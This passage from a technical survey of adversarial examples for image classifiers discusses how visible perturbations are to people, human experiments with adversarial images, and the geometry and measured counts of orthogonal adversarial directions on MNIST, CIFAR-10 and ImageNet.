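The brighter picture and the grainy one are equally far from the original in both norms. The black speck has almost the same ℓ2 length but changes only 49 pixels. Moving the edge by one pixel changes a column of 224 pixels, or 672 values, from one extreme to the other. This change is twice as long as the grain in ℓ2 and 32 times the usual ℓ∞ budget, yet few people would spot it without switching back and forth between the two pictures. Shifting a whole photograph by one pixel has a similar effect along every sharp edge.

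Psychologists describe visibility in terms of the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person can detect. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (2026) gives a common approximation, a generalised form of Weber's law:

JND(X) = kX + X₀

Here X is the strength of the signal already present, k depends on the kind of stimulus, and X₀ matters mainly when the signal is weak. Suppose, for illustration, that k is 0.1 and X₀ is 2 steps. A signal of 20 steps would then hide changes of up to 4 steps, and a signal of 100 steps would hide changes of up to 12. A change of 8 steps would be visible against the weaker signal but not against the stronger one, even though a single ε sets the same limit for both.

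An attacker can take advantage of this. *IAP* (2025) studies adversarial patches, which are perturbations confined to a small area of the image. In its test, 28 people with a background in machine learning looked at pairs of clean and patched images. They identified 94.5 per cent of the patched images made by a standard method, but only 4.2 per cent of those made by a method that accounts for visibility when placing and designing the patch.

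### Perceptual distance measures

Several measures are designed to match human judgement more closely than a norm does. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images within small windows, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS passes both images through a trained network and compares the resulting activations, using weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity, and equals 0 for identical images.

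*RAID* (2025), a collection of perturbed images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports both measures:

| ℓ∞ budget | Average SSIM | Average LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 16/255 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 32/255 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Both measures get worse as the budget grows, but neither has a threshold at which people stop seeing the difference, so *RAID* doesn't call even its smallest perturbations imperceptible. An average over the whole image can also hide a small but obvious patch. Because LPIPS relies on a neural network, an attacker can also search for changes that fool both LPIPS and the classifier.

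Fazlija and colleagues cite earlier evidence that automated measures predict human perception poorly. They tried GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, as a first screen for visible alterations. It consistently flagged images from only four of the six attacks, although people had noticed alterations from all six.

### Naming the object

People usually still name the object correctly even when they can see something is wrong with the picture. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that participants made relatively few errors when classifying single adversarial images, even at 16 steps. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019) attacked programs that locate the joints of a human body and reported that the perturbations did not interfere with people's own performance.

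This changes when the perturbations come from adversarially trained models and are somewhat larger. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people images for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose one of nine animal categories, such as dog, bird or crab. The perturbations came from several versions of ResNet50 and had ℓ2 lengths of up to 30, which was within the range that Gaziv and colleagues had expected people to tolerate. Random noise of length 30 leaves human recognition intact.

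Perturbations from the standard model had almost no effect on people's answers. With perturbations of length 30 from a model adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3, about 90 per cent of answers no longer matched the original category. When the perturbation targeted a particular category, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, against about 11 per cent for random guessing. Blending in a real photograph from the target category, up to the same length, had no such effect. The disruption was much the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so short viewing time did not explain it.

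A perturbation of length 30 is small compared with the distance of about 130 between typical ImageNet photographs, but it is visible. Its root-mean-square change is about 20 steps per value, well above the level at which people detected changes in the bird pictures. Effects on naming began at shorter lengths, however. With the most effective model, a perturbation of length about 9, shorter than the grain in the table of norms, could steer people to a chosen category 10 per cent of the time.

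These results cast doubt on the assumption that a small perturbation doesn't change an image's true label. If most people now see a bird in what was a picture of a dog, the answer "bird" is arguably no longer a mistake, as with the handwritten 3 altered into an 8. The length of the perturbation isn't enough to determine whether the true label has changed, because perturbations of length 30 from the standard model didn't change people's answers.

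### Influence on people's choices

When people name an object, their answer depends mostly on the object, so a weak influence from the perturbation may not show. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues reduced the object's influence by showing images very briefly. Veerabadran and colleagues include this experiment as the first in their series. Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid sequence of random patterns. They then chose between the true class and the class the perturbation aimed at, for example dog and cat. The perturbations had a budget of 32 steps and were made using ten networks whose input passed through a layer that imitated the blurring of the retina.

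For comparison, participants also saw images with the same perturbations added upside down. Flipping a perturbation preserves its size but removes most of its effect on networks. Error rates were 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbations (95 per cent confidence interval).

This result has other possible explanations. A perturbation of 32 steps may cover features that distinguish a dog from a cat. In a version of the cat and dog test without a time limit, people still made errors on 13.5 per cent of images with upright perturbations and 8.9 per cent of the controls, so covered features may account for some of the effect. People also had only two answers to choose from, so they may have chosen "cat" because the image looked less like a dog, not because it looked more like a cat.

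Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran three more experiments with smaller perturbations, of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, and unlimited viewing time. People saw two perturbed versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like a named class:

- In Experiment 2, both versions showed, say, a cat. One perturbation raised the networks' confidence in "cat" and the other lowered it, and people chose the more cat-like image.
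- In Experiment 3, the photograph showed something else. One version had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had the same perturbation mirrored left to right.
- In Experiment 4, the two perturbations aimed at different wrong classes, such as cat and truck. Some blocks of trials asked which image looked more like a cat, and others which looked more like a truck.

Each design makes up for a weakness in another. In Experiment 2, people might prefer an image because the perturbation has sharpened it. In Experiment 3, they might choose whichever image looks more distorted. The images perturbed towards the target class did look more distorted than the mirrored controls, but a separate test showed that people weren't choosing on that basis. Experiment 4 rules out any fixed preference for one image, because people's answers about the same pair changed with the question. However, the question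 can seem absurd, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

The experiments had 389, 396 and 389 participants. Averaged over the four budgets, people agreed with the networks on about 53 to 55 per cent of trials in Experiment 2 and 55 to 57 per cent in Experiments 3 and 4, where chance is 50 per cent. The effect grew with the budget but was reliable even at 2 steps. In Experiment 4, people followed the 2-step perturbation on 52 per cent of trials, while a network that was not used to make the perturbations followed it on 85.3 per cent. If we assume that choices are random unless the perturbation sways them, it swayed people on about 4 per cent of trials and the network on about 71 per cent.

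The effect disappeared when Veerabadran and colleagues shuffled the data, and in Experiment 4 it didn't depend on a few unusual images. They found no credible evidence that the effect was stronger for perturbations that scored as more conspicuous on a version of SSIM. Adversarial perturbations therefore do influence people, though very weakly. The influence may be conscious, since many participants could probably see the 16-step perturbations.

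A fifth experiment compared perturbations from convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbourhoods, with perturbations from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. At 16 steps, people more often judged that the self-attention perturbations made an image resemble the target class. Those perturbations also contained more edges. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks respond to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

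### Guessing the network's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could guess a network's mistaken label. In most of their eight experiments, they told participants that a machine had labelled the images and asked them to pick its answer. In the first experiment, 98 per cent of participants matched the network more often than chance.

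Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this way of counting says little about how much people and networks agree. In an experiment with 48 images and 48 possible labels, a participant who matched the network on just two images counted as agreeing with it. By the same method, about 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would have "agreed". None of the 335 real participants in the two experiments of this kind matched the network on half of the images. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the average agreement, including these results:

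| Images | Possible answers | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patterns, with the network's label and a random one | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Synthetic patterns, with all labels | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Images resembling television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a visible patch | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with altered surface textures | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

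In their new experiments, people agreed with the network 49.8 per cent of the time on ten synthetic patterns when the wrong answers were random, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. When the wrong answers shared obvious features with the pattern, such as an orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5 per cent. For new static-like images, agreement was no better than chance. People seem to have guessed sensibly from colours and simple shapes.

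Most of these images were not small perturbations of photographs. The synthetic patterns and static never showed a real object, and some of the digits had up to 14 per cent of their pixels changed. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the perturbed panda, even when forced to choose. They argue that this is weak evidence about how people recognise objects, because the changes are too small for the eye to detect and sometimes too small for the screen to display.

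Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also make mistakes when an object changes colour or pose, which people can see but ignore. Experiments by Gaziv and colleagues are further evidence that limited eyesight is not the whole explanation. Perturbations from an adversarially trained model changed people's answers, but perturbations of the same length from a standard model hardly ever did. Limited eyesight can explain this difference only if the standard model's changes, at around 20 steps per value, were mostly too fine-grained for people to see.

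## What counts as one adversarial direction

The number of adversarial directions around an image depends on how they are counted, even when the decision boundary is a single flat surface. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072 coordinates, lies at ℓ2 distance r from such a boundary, and perturbations can have length up to ε. Depending on the counting rule, the answer is infinitely many, about (ε/r)², one, or a vanishingly small share of all directions.

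### All the directions that work

Let n be the direction of the perpendicular from the image to the boundary. An image that moves a distance t at an angle θ to n gets closer to the boundary by t cos θ. It arrives when t cos θ equals r, so the boundary distance in that direction is r/cos θ. The direction is adversarial if this distance is no more than ε, which means that

cos θ ≥ r/ε.

If the perturbation budget ε equals r, only the perpendicular direction is adversarial. Any larger budget allows a cone of infinitely many directions around the perpendicular. The cone includes every direction within 60 degrees of the perpendicular when ε = 2r, and within about 78 degrees when ε = 5r.

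Most of these directions are near-copies of others. One way to discount copies is to count only linearly independent directions, meaning that none is a combination of the rest. For any budget above r, this count is 3,072, because n and slightly tilted versions of it, one for each of the other 3,071 dimensions, are all independent. The count is just the number of dimensions in the image format, so it doesn't measure anything about the network.

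Another option is to measure the cone as a share of all directions. Draw a ball of radius 1 around the image and consider the part of it inside the cone. If ε is at least √2 times r, that part fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − (r/ε)²). Volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, so

share ≤ (1 − (r/ε)²)^(d/2) ≤ exp(−d(r/ε)²/2).

At ε = 2r the exponent is −384, so the bound is about 10^−167. (The middle expression gives a tighter bound of about 10^−192.) At ε = 5r the bound is about 10^−27.

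In three dimensions, a cone reaching 60 degrees from its axis contains a quarter of all directions. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to n, so hardly any fall inside the cone. Trying directions at random would never turn up one that worked at ε = 2r, but someone who knew the gradient would find one immediately. The share of directions that work therefore measures how likely an accidental error is, not how hard it is to cause one on purpose.

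### The largest set at right angles

Researchers who count adversarial directions usually require them to be orthogonal. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved the maximum number of such directions. In the example, it is (ε/r)² rounded down, or d, the number of dimensions, if that is smaller.

The upper limit follows from Pythagoras's theorem. Take k orthogonal directions, each of length 1, and let c₁, c₂, …, cₖ be their cosines with n. These cosines are the coordinates of n along the k directions. Since n has length 1,

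c₁² + c₂² + … + cₖ² ≤ 1.

Every adversarial direction has a cosine of at least r/ε, so the sum is at least k(r/ε)². Hence k ≤ (ε/r)².

To reach the maximum, choose k orthogonal directions so that n lies at the same angle to all of them. For k = 4, let n be the first axis of a four-dimensional part of pixel space, (1, 0, 0, 0), and take

- (1, 1, 1, 1)/2
- (1, 1, −1, −1)/2
- (1, −1, 1, −1)/2
- (1, −1, −1, 1)/2

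Each of the four directions has length 1, any two have a dot product of zero, and each has a cosine of 1/2 with n, so the image reaches the boundary after moving 2r along any of them. For other values of k, the normalised sum of any k orthogonal unit vectors, (e₁ + … + eₖ)/√k, has a cosine of 1/√k with each of them. Rotating the whole set until this sum points along n gives k directions that all cross the boundary at r√k. A budget of ε = 2r therefore allows four orthogonal directions, ε = 5r allows 25, and doubling the budget quadruples the number.

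Tramèr and colleagues write the condition in terms of the loss, because they don't know r for a real network. Let g be the gradient of the loss and γ the increase in loss needed for an error. A perturbation of length ε in a direction u raises the loss by about ε(g·u), so u works if g·u ≥ γ/ε. Dividing by the length of g turns this into a condition on the cosine:

cosine of u with g ≥ α, where α = γ/(ε‖g‖).

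The largest orthogonal set then has 1/α² members, rounded down. The ratio γ/‖g‖ corresponds to r because a linear loss rises by γ over that distance. The preprint inverts α, giving it as ε‖g‖/γ, which would make the number of directions fall as the budget grew.

Tramèr and colleagues build such a set around the gradient for several values of γ, test every perturbation on the network, and keep the set with the most successful ones. They call the result a gradient-aligned adversarial subspace. "Subspace" is slightly misleading, because the space spanned by adversarial directions also contains their opposites, which lead away from a flat boundary. But mixtures with no negative weights do work. Moving the image by ε along any such mixture of the four directions above brings it at least as close to the boundary as moving it by ε along one of them.

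The count also depends heavily on requiring exact right angles. Suppose e₁ to e₃₀₇₁ are unit vectors orthogonal to n and to one another. Each of the 3,071 directions 0.5n + 0.866eᵢ lies at 60 degrees to n and so works at ε = 2r. Any two of them are about 75.5 degrees apart. If the directions must be exactly orthogonal, at most four can work at this ε. At ε = 5r, the same construction gives 3,071 directions that are 87.7 degrees apart, but at most 25 working directions can be exactly orthogonal to one another.

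These limits apply to an ℓ2 budget. For the ℓ∞ norm, Tramèr and colleagues leave the size of the largest orthogonal set as an open problem. A simple lower bound comes from dividing the pixel values into k groups with equal total weight in the score and changing one group at a time. The k perturbations are orthogonal because they have no pixel values in common, but each needs k times the smallest successful ℓ∞ budget. Under ℓ2, k orthogonal directions need only √k times the smallest successful budget.

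### Taking the nearest crossing first

A greedy search first finds the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then the shortest one at right angles to the first, then the shortest one at right angles to both, and so on. With one flat boundary, the first perturbation is along the perpendicular n. Every direction at right angles to n runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it, so the search finds only one direction, however large a perturbation is allowed.

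| Budget | Share of all directions, at most | Linearly independent | Orthogonal, at most | Found by greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2r | about 10^−167 | 3,072 | 4 | 1 |
| 5r | about 10^−27 | 3,072 | 25 | 1 |
| 10r | about 10^−7 | 3,072 | 100 | 1 |

The squared cosines between the gradient and a set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1. Greedy search uses this whole total on its first direction, while the gradient-aligned construction divides it equally among its directions. At ε = 5r, greedy search therefore gives one direction and the gradient-aligned construction gives 25 for the same network, image and budget. If the boundary is flat, the larger count depends only on the ratio of ε to r.

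Tramèr and colleagues saw a similar gap on MNIST. They tried two methods that find one perturbation, then require the next to be orthogonal to it. One, which approximates the loss by a quadratic function, found 1.00 directions per image on average, because the loss was so nearly linear that the best perturbation orthogonal to the first didn't fool the network. The other, which searches only the region around the image where the network is exactly linear, found 2.58. The gradient-aligned construction found 44.28.

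Paiton and colleagues use greedy search on CIFAR-10. At each step, a general-purpose optimiser looks for a short perturbation that causes an error, keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, and is orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Including the pixel limits in the search keeps the perturbations orthogonal. Tramèr and colleagues instead add a perturbation first and then clip values that fall outside the range, which can change the angles between perturbations. For example, the perturbations (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.3) are orthogonal, but if the first pixel has a value of 0.9, clipping shortens them to (0.1, 0.3) and (0.1, −0.3), which are about 143 degrees apart.

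### Greedy search with ten classes

A CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong classes, and each may have its own boundary with the true class. If all nine boundaries are flat, greedy search finds at most nine directions. This limit follows from elementary geometry and is not a cited result.

The perturbations that keep all pixel values in range and raise the "dog" score to at least the true class's score form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two members stays inside the set. Let δ be the shortest member. Every other member must extend at least as far as δ in δ's direction. If one didn't, the line from δ to it would initially get closer to the original image, so the set would contain a perturbation shorter than δ. A perturbation at right angles to δ doesn't extend in that direction at all, so it can't be in the set.

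Therefore, once greedy search has chosen δ, no later direction can make "dog" overtake the true class. Each later perturbation must be orthogonal to the earlier ones. This restriction keeps the sets convex, so the same argument applies at every step. Each step eliminates at least one wrong class, so none are left after nine steps.

The argument doesn't depend on the budget, and it allows for the limits on pixel values. It needs only convex sets, so it also covers boundaries that bulge towards the image, like the near side of a ball, which have a convex region behind them. A greedy count above nine is therefore evidence against both flat boundaries and boundaries that all bulge towards the image. Paiton and colleagues' search reached 50 directions for each of their 100 images.

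The derivation assumes an exact search, which Paiton and colleagues note is infeasible for deep networks. If the first direction is 10 degrees off the perpendicular to a single flat boundary, a second direction at right angles to the first crosses the same boundary at about 5.8r. If the error is 1 degree, the second crossing is at about 57r. Small search errors can therefore add directions, but only with much longer perturbations, so the distances are needed to interpret the count.

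A gradient-aligned count above nine does not imply that the boundaries are curved. Nine flat boundaries, none closer than r, could allow as many as 9(ε/r)² orthogonal directions, because the Pythagorean limit applies to each boundary separately. That is 36 directions at ε = 2r and 225 at ε = 5r.

### The cost of a random direction

An attacker who can't choose the direction needs a much longer perturbation. As in the linear argument, a random direction is typically about √d times less effective than the best one, because its squared cosine with n averages 1/d. If the image can move either way along a random line, it therefore reaches the boundary after about r√d, or 55r. This is only a rough scale, since the distance is under 34r for about one random line in ten and over 82r for half of them.

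If r is 0.1, a perturbation of length r√d changes each CIFAR-10 value by about 25 steps on a 255-step scale, a change people can see. The shortest adversarial perturbation changes each value by less than half a step on average.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied an intermediate case. Chance picks a subspace of m dimensions, and the attacker then picks the best direction within it. For a flat boundary, the best direction is the projection of n onto the subspace. The squared length of this projection averages m/d, so the boundary distance is about

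r√(d/m).

In a random subspace with 1 per cent of the dimensions, about 31, the nearest crossing is about 10r away. The distance falls to 3.2r with 10 per cent of the dimensions and to 1.4r with half of them. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that a network is vulnerable even to noise that is "overwhelmingly random and only mildly adversarial".

Random subspaces also show why a budget of ε allows about (ε/r)² orthogonal directions. A random subspace needs about d(r/ε)² dimensions to contain an adversarial direction within that budget. Dividing the 3,072-dimensional pixel space at random into four orthogonal subspaces of 768 dimensions puts the boundary about 2r away in each, since √(3,072/768) = 2. The nearest crossings in these subspaces form an approximate version of the four-member set. With 25 subspaces of about 123 dimensions, the crossings are at around 5r.

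For curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues prove a similar rule, with somewhat wider limits, provided that the curvature is small enough. A smaller subspace requires a flatter boundary, because the crossing lies further from the image. For a subspace with 1 per cent of the dimensions, the guarantee requires a radius of curvature of at least about 500r. This condition applies separately to each pair of classes, and only to boundaries that are reasonably close, so sharp corners where two boundaries meet don't violate it.

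They tested the rule with LeNet networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two VGG networks on ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each network and a new random subspace for every image. The measured distance averaged 1.00 to 1.01 times the prediction when the subspace had a quarter of the image's dimensions, and 1.04 to 1.10 times when it had a hundredth. Individual results varied more on small images. With a hundredth of the dimensions, the standard deviation of this ratio was 0.34 on MNIST but at most 0.08 on ImageNet.

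In another demonstration, the attacker could add only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", at various positions and sizes. These combinations formed a subspace with about one dimension for every 228 in pixel space. The hidden words made a network label a photograph as a pineapple, although the picture looked unchanged. This subspace wasn't uniformly random, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to it.

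### Success rates in random subspaces

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured how often an attack succeeds at a given perturbation budget, rather than the distance to the decision boundary. They ran projected gradient attacks on a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet. For each image they drew a new subspace V, usually by choosing at random which pixel values the attack could change. They varied both the budget and the dimension of V.

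Success turned out to depend on a single quantity,

ε(dim V/dim X)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here X is the full pixel space and p identifies the norm that limits the perturbation. The success-rate curves for different subspace sizes almost coincided when plotted against this quantity, but were separate when plotted against ε alone.

For the ℓ2 norm, p and q are both 2, and the formula contains the same square root as Fawzi and colleagues' rule. For the ℓ∞ norm, q is 1, so an attacker who may change only a tenth of the pixel values needs ten times the budget for the same success rate, compared with about 3.2 times under ℓ2. In the linear argument, the effect on the score under ℓ∞ is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights on the values the attacker may change, and a random tenth of the values has about a tenth of the total. Under ℓ2, the effect depends on the square root of the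 sum of the squared weights, which falls only by a factor of √10.

The rule fails at p = 1, where the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. The exponent 1/q is zero there, so the size of the subspace shouldn't matter. In a linear model, the most effective ℓ1 perturbation puts the whole budget on the pixel value with the largest weight, and a big random subset usually contains a weight nearly as large. In the experiments, the curves converged when V had a substantial share of the dimensions, but not when it was small. Godfrey and colleagues tried a correction based on the expected largest weight in a random sample. It worked reasonably well for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected for somewhat larger ones. The attack itself may also have contributed to the mismatch, because its success on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell at the largest ℓ1 budgets.

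Their success rates include images that the network already misclassified before any change, so the rates are above zero even with a perturbation budget of zero. The main result is still good evidence that networks respond almost linearly when the subspace is random. It doesn't conflict with a greedy count above nine, because random subspaces overlap little with any small set of special directions. A boundary could curve strongly along a few dozen directions without much effect on these averages.

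### Subspaces that work for many images

Some subspaces contain no adversarial direction at any budget. With a flat boundary, this happens if the whole subspace is at right angles to the gradient. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, define the subspaces that do work for most images. Their theory is for two classes, with f as the score and images from the class where f is positive. Let η(x) be the gradient of f at image x, scaled to length 1. A subspace V is adversarially (α, δ)-viable if

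the projection of η(x) onto V has length at least α, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance r from the image. If the boundary's unit normal has a projection of length α onto a subspace V, the shortest perturbation in V that reaches the boundary has length r/α. V therefore contains an adversarial direction if α is at least r/ε, where ε is the maximum perturbation length allowed.

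A random k-dimensional subspace is viable with α = √(k/d) − t and δ = 2exp(−t²d/2), for any positive t below √(k/d). With k = 768 and t = 0.05, α is 0.45 and δ is about 0.04. So at least 95 per cent of the time, a perturbation in the subspace no larger than about 2.2r can move the image to a flat boundary.

A chosen subspace can do as well with far fewer dimensions if the gradients of different images point in similar directions. Dohmatob and colleagues collect the gradient directions of many images and take the k leading eigenvectors of their covariance matrix, the directions that account for most of the variation. If these account for a share s of the total, the subspace is viable for any α below √s, with δ = (1 − s)/(1 − α²). If s is 0.9 and α is 0.5, at least 87 per cent of images have a large enough projection to cross a flat boundary at 2r. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in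 this guarantee, so one dimension would be enough if a single direction accounted for 90 per cent of the variation.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) gives an MNIST example of how much the choice of subspace matters. Removing each perturbation's component in one chosen seven-dimensional subspace eliminated about two thirds of the adversarial effect. Removing the component in a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. The projection rule predicts the second result, since seven random dimensions out of 784 contain on average less than 1 per cent of a perturbation's squared length.

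For curved boundaries, viability isn't enough, because the gradient may change before the image reaches the boundary. Dohmatob and colleagues therefore also require that, for most images, the gradient has length at least β and changes by no more than θ within the budget. The useful alignment then falls from α to α − θ/β. They prove that these conditions hold for certain wide networks with random weights in all but the last layer, and for two-layer networks whose weights barely change during training. They couldn't extend the proof to fully trained networks, but in their experiments a fully trained LeNet that distinguished handwritten 0s from 8s was fooled at least as often as the formula predicts.

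## How many orthogonal directions have been measured

Researchers have counted orthogonal adversarial directions on three image datasets. On MNIST, the average was about 44 per image for one network and 15 for another. On CIFAR-10, every image tested had at least 50. On ImageNet, 30 per cent of images had more than 50. The counts come from different search methods and perturbation sizes, and the method used for the MNIST averages is flawed.

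### The first counts, on MNIST

Tramèr and colleagues made the first direct count in 2017, using their gradient-aligned construction and an ℓ2 budget of 5. On a 784-pixel image, that budget allows a root-mean-square change of about 46 steps per pixel, which people can easily see.

For a small fully connected network, the measured average was 44.28 successful orthogonal perturbations per image, with over 200 for the most vulnerable images. For a network with three convolutional layers, the average was 15.18.

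For a flat boundary, the (ε/r)² rule gives a boundary distance of about 0.75 for a count of 44 and about 0.35 for a count of 200. But Tramèr and colleagues also measured boundary distances along the gradient for a deeper fully connected network. The average was 1.64, and a flat boundary at that distance would allow only nine directions.

Part of the gap may come from averaging, because a few very vulnerable images can raise the average count far above what is typical. Suppose half the images lie 0.5 from the boundary and the other half lie 2.78 from it. The average distance is 1.64, but the first half have 100 directions each and the second half have three, for an average of about 51.

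Tramèr and colleagues also tested random perturbations of length 5 from the space spanned by each image's directions. These fooled the fully connected network 99 per cent of the time and the convolutional network 80 per cent of the time, which the researchers took as evidence that the errors fill a connected region. The 99 per cent figure fits the linear account if the perturbations combined the directions without negative weights, since all such combinations work when the boundary is flat. If the perturbations were sampled evenly from the whole space, including directions that lead away from the boundary, the linear account would predict a success rate of only about 16 per cent.

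### The dispute over clipping

Tramèr and colleagues clipped any pixel values that their perturbations pushed outside the valid range. Paiton and colleagues object that clipping changes the angles between perturbations. They measured the angles between the clipped perturbations for 100 MNIST images and found that no pair was exactly orthogonal.

MNIST images are especially prone to this problem. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports that over 80 per cent of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1. Suppose two orthogonal perturbations are applied to an area where every pixel is 0, and each raises half the pixels and lowers the other half by the same amount. Clipping removes the decreases, so each perturbation now changes only half the pixels, and the two overlap on a quarter of the area. The angle between them falls from 90 degrees to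 60, and each loses about 30 per cent of its length.

The figure of 44.28 is not strictly a count of orthogonal directions, because the perturbations that fooled the network were not the orthogonal ones. Even small departures from right angles can allow many more directions.

The true number is not necessarily smaller, because clipping also weakens perturbations, and some that failed might have succeeded at full length. Paiton and colleagues did not repeat the count on the same networks with valid perturbations, so their results don't show whether it is smaller.

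### A search that respects the pixel limits

The greedy search by Paiton and colleagues needs no clipping. Its m-th direction from an image x is the perturbation δₘ that solves

minimise 1/L(x + δₘ) + κ‖δₘ‖₂,

where L is the cross-entropy loss for the true class. The solution must meet three conditions:

- at least one wrong class has a higher score than the true class;
- every pixel value of x + δₘ lies between 0 and 1;
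- δₘ is at right angles to every perturbation already found.

The first term of the objective shrinks as the network loses confidence in the true class, so minimizing it moves the image towards an error. The second term keeps the perturbation short. A binary search sets κ, the weight on length, and Ipopt, a standard solver for constrained problems, minimizes the objective subject to the conditions.

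The loss alone isn't enough, because it can also rise when the network spreads its confidence evenly over all ten classes and no wrong class scores highest. The condition on the scores rules this out without naming a target class, so the solver can use whichever wrong class is easiest to reach.

The main comparison was between two ResNet-50 models, which are convolutional networks with 50 layers. One was a standard model and the other was trained on adversarial perturbations with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. It used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that both models classified correctly.

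The search found 50 directions for every image before Paiton and colleagues stopped it to limit computation, so 50 is a lower bound. The search wasn't guaranteed to find the shortest perturbations, but the bound still holds because each perturbation it found causes an error, stays within the pixel limits and is orthogonal to the others. A better search could only show that the boundary is closer.

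### The length of the first ten directions

The search had no fixed perturbation budget, so the figure of 50 doesn't say how many directions work at a given size. For the first ten directions, Paiton and colleagues report each model's accuracy after images move a set distance along one of them:

| ℓ2 length | Standard, direction 1 | Standard, direction 10 | Adversarially trained, direction 1 | Adversarially trained, direction 10 |
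|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

The top row is below 100 per cent even though both models classified all 100 images correctly. Each figure appears to be the share of those images still classified correctly, multiplied by the model's accuracy on unmodified test images. For example, 1.91 is 2 per cent of 95.25, so two images kept their label.

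Read this way, the table shows that about 89 of the 100 images have at least ten orthogonal adversarial directions within a length of 0.25 in the standard model, and all 100 do within 0.5. These lengths amount to average changes of only about 1.2 and 2.3 steps per pixel value.

After adversarial training, most images still have at least ten orthogonal directions that lead to errors, but the perturbations must be several times as long. At a length of 0.5, only 28 images change class along their first direction, seven along their second and four along their tenth. At a length of 2, 97 images change class along their first direction and 81 along their tenth.

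Flat boundaries would allow at most nine directions, and the distances also help to rule out search error as the reason for the higher count. In the standard model, the typical first crossing is at slightly more than 0.1 and the typical tenth is at less than 0.25, at most about two and a half times as far. If the boundaries were flat, the search would have had to miss the best direction by more than 20 degrees to find a tenth crossing that close.

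The distance kept rising over all 50 directions, but more and more slowly, with most of the increase in the first few. Paiton and colleagues repeated the search on WideResNet-70-16, a larger network. The two standard models gave nearly the same distances. The larger adversarially trained model had longer distances than the smaller one, but by much less than the gap between standard and adversarially trained models.

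### When the perturbations become visible

Paiton and colleagues judged that perturbations became noticeable at around direction 20 for the adversarially trained model and only after direction 50 for the standard one. They based this on looking at example images, which is weaker evidence than the trials that asked people to spot changes. If they are right, each CIFAR-10 image has at least 50 orthogonal directions in which an unnoticeable change fools the standard model.

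No single length separates the visible perturbations from the rest. With the adversarially trained model, a perturbation of length 1.12 made a ship look like a car at first glance, but a horse with a perturbation of length 1.2 was still clearly a horse. This model's perturbations of boats towards "car" sometimes added shapes that looked like wheels.

### Between the directions

A classifier could make errors along 50 separate directions and still label the space between them correctly. To test this, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions from the subspace spanned by the first few of the 50 directions, then did the same for larger subspaces until all 50 were included. They used a binary search along each random direction to find where the label changed.

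They then divided the longest of these sampled distances by the longest distance along the original directions. A ratio of 2 means that the boundary is twice as far away somewhere between the original directions as it is along the farthest of them. The ratios were consistently lower for the adversarially trained model. In most cross-sections of the standard model, the distance changed smoothly from one direction to another, but in some the boundary was much farther away between the two directions.

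Random sampling adds little uncertainty to these averages. For one image's 50-dimensional subspace, ten separate batches of 100 directions gave an average distance of 0.0933, with a standard deviation of 0.0007.

A more serious limitation is that the average distances include only directions that cross the boundary within the valid pixel range. At least 40 per cent of the sampled directions did so for the standard model, and at least 60 per cent for the adversarially trained one. In the remaining directions, the boundary may be very far away. If the boundary were flat, half of all directions would lead away from it and never cross it. The results are good evidence against isolated spikes, but they don't show that the boundary is close in every direction within the subspace.

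### Which wrong classes lie nearby

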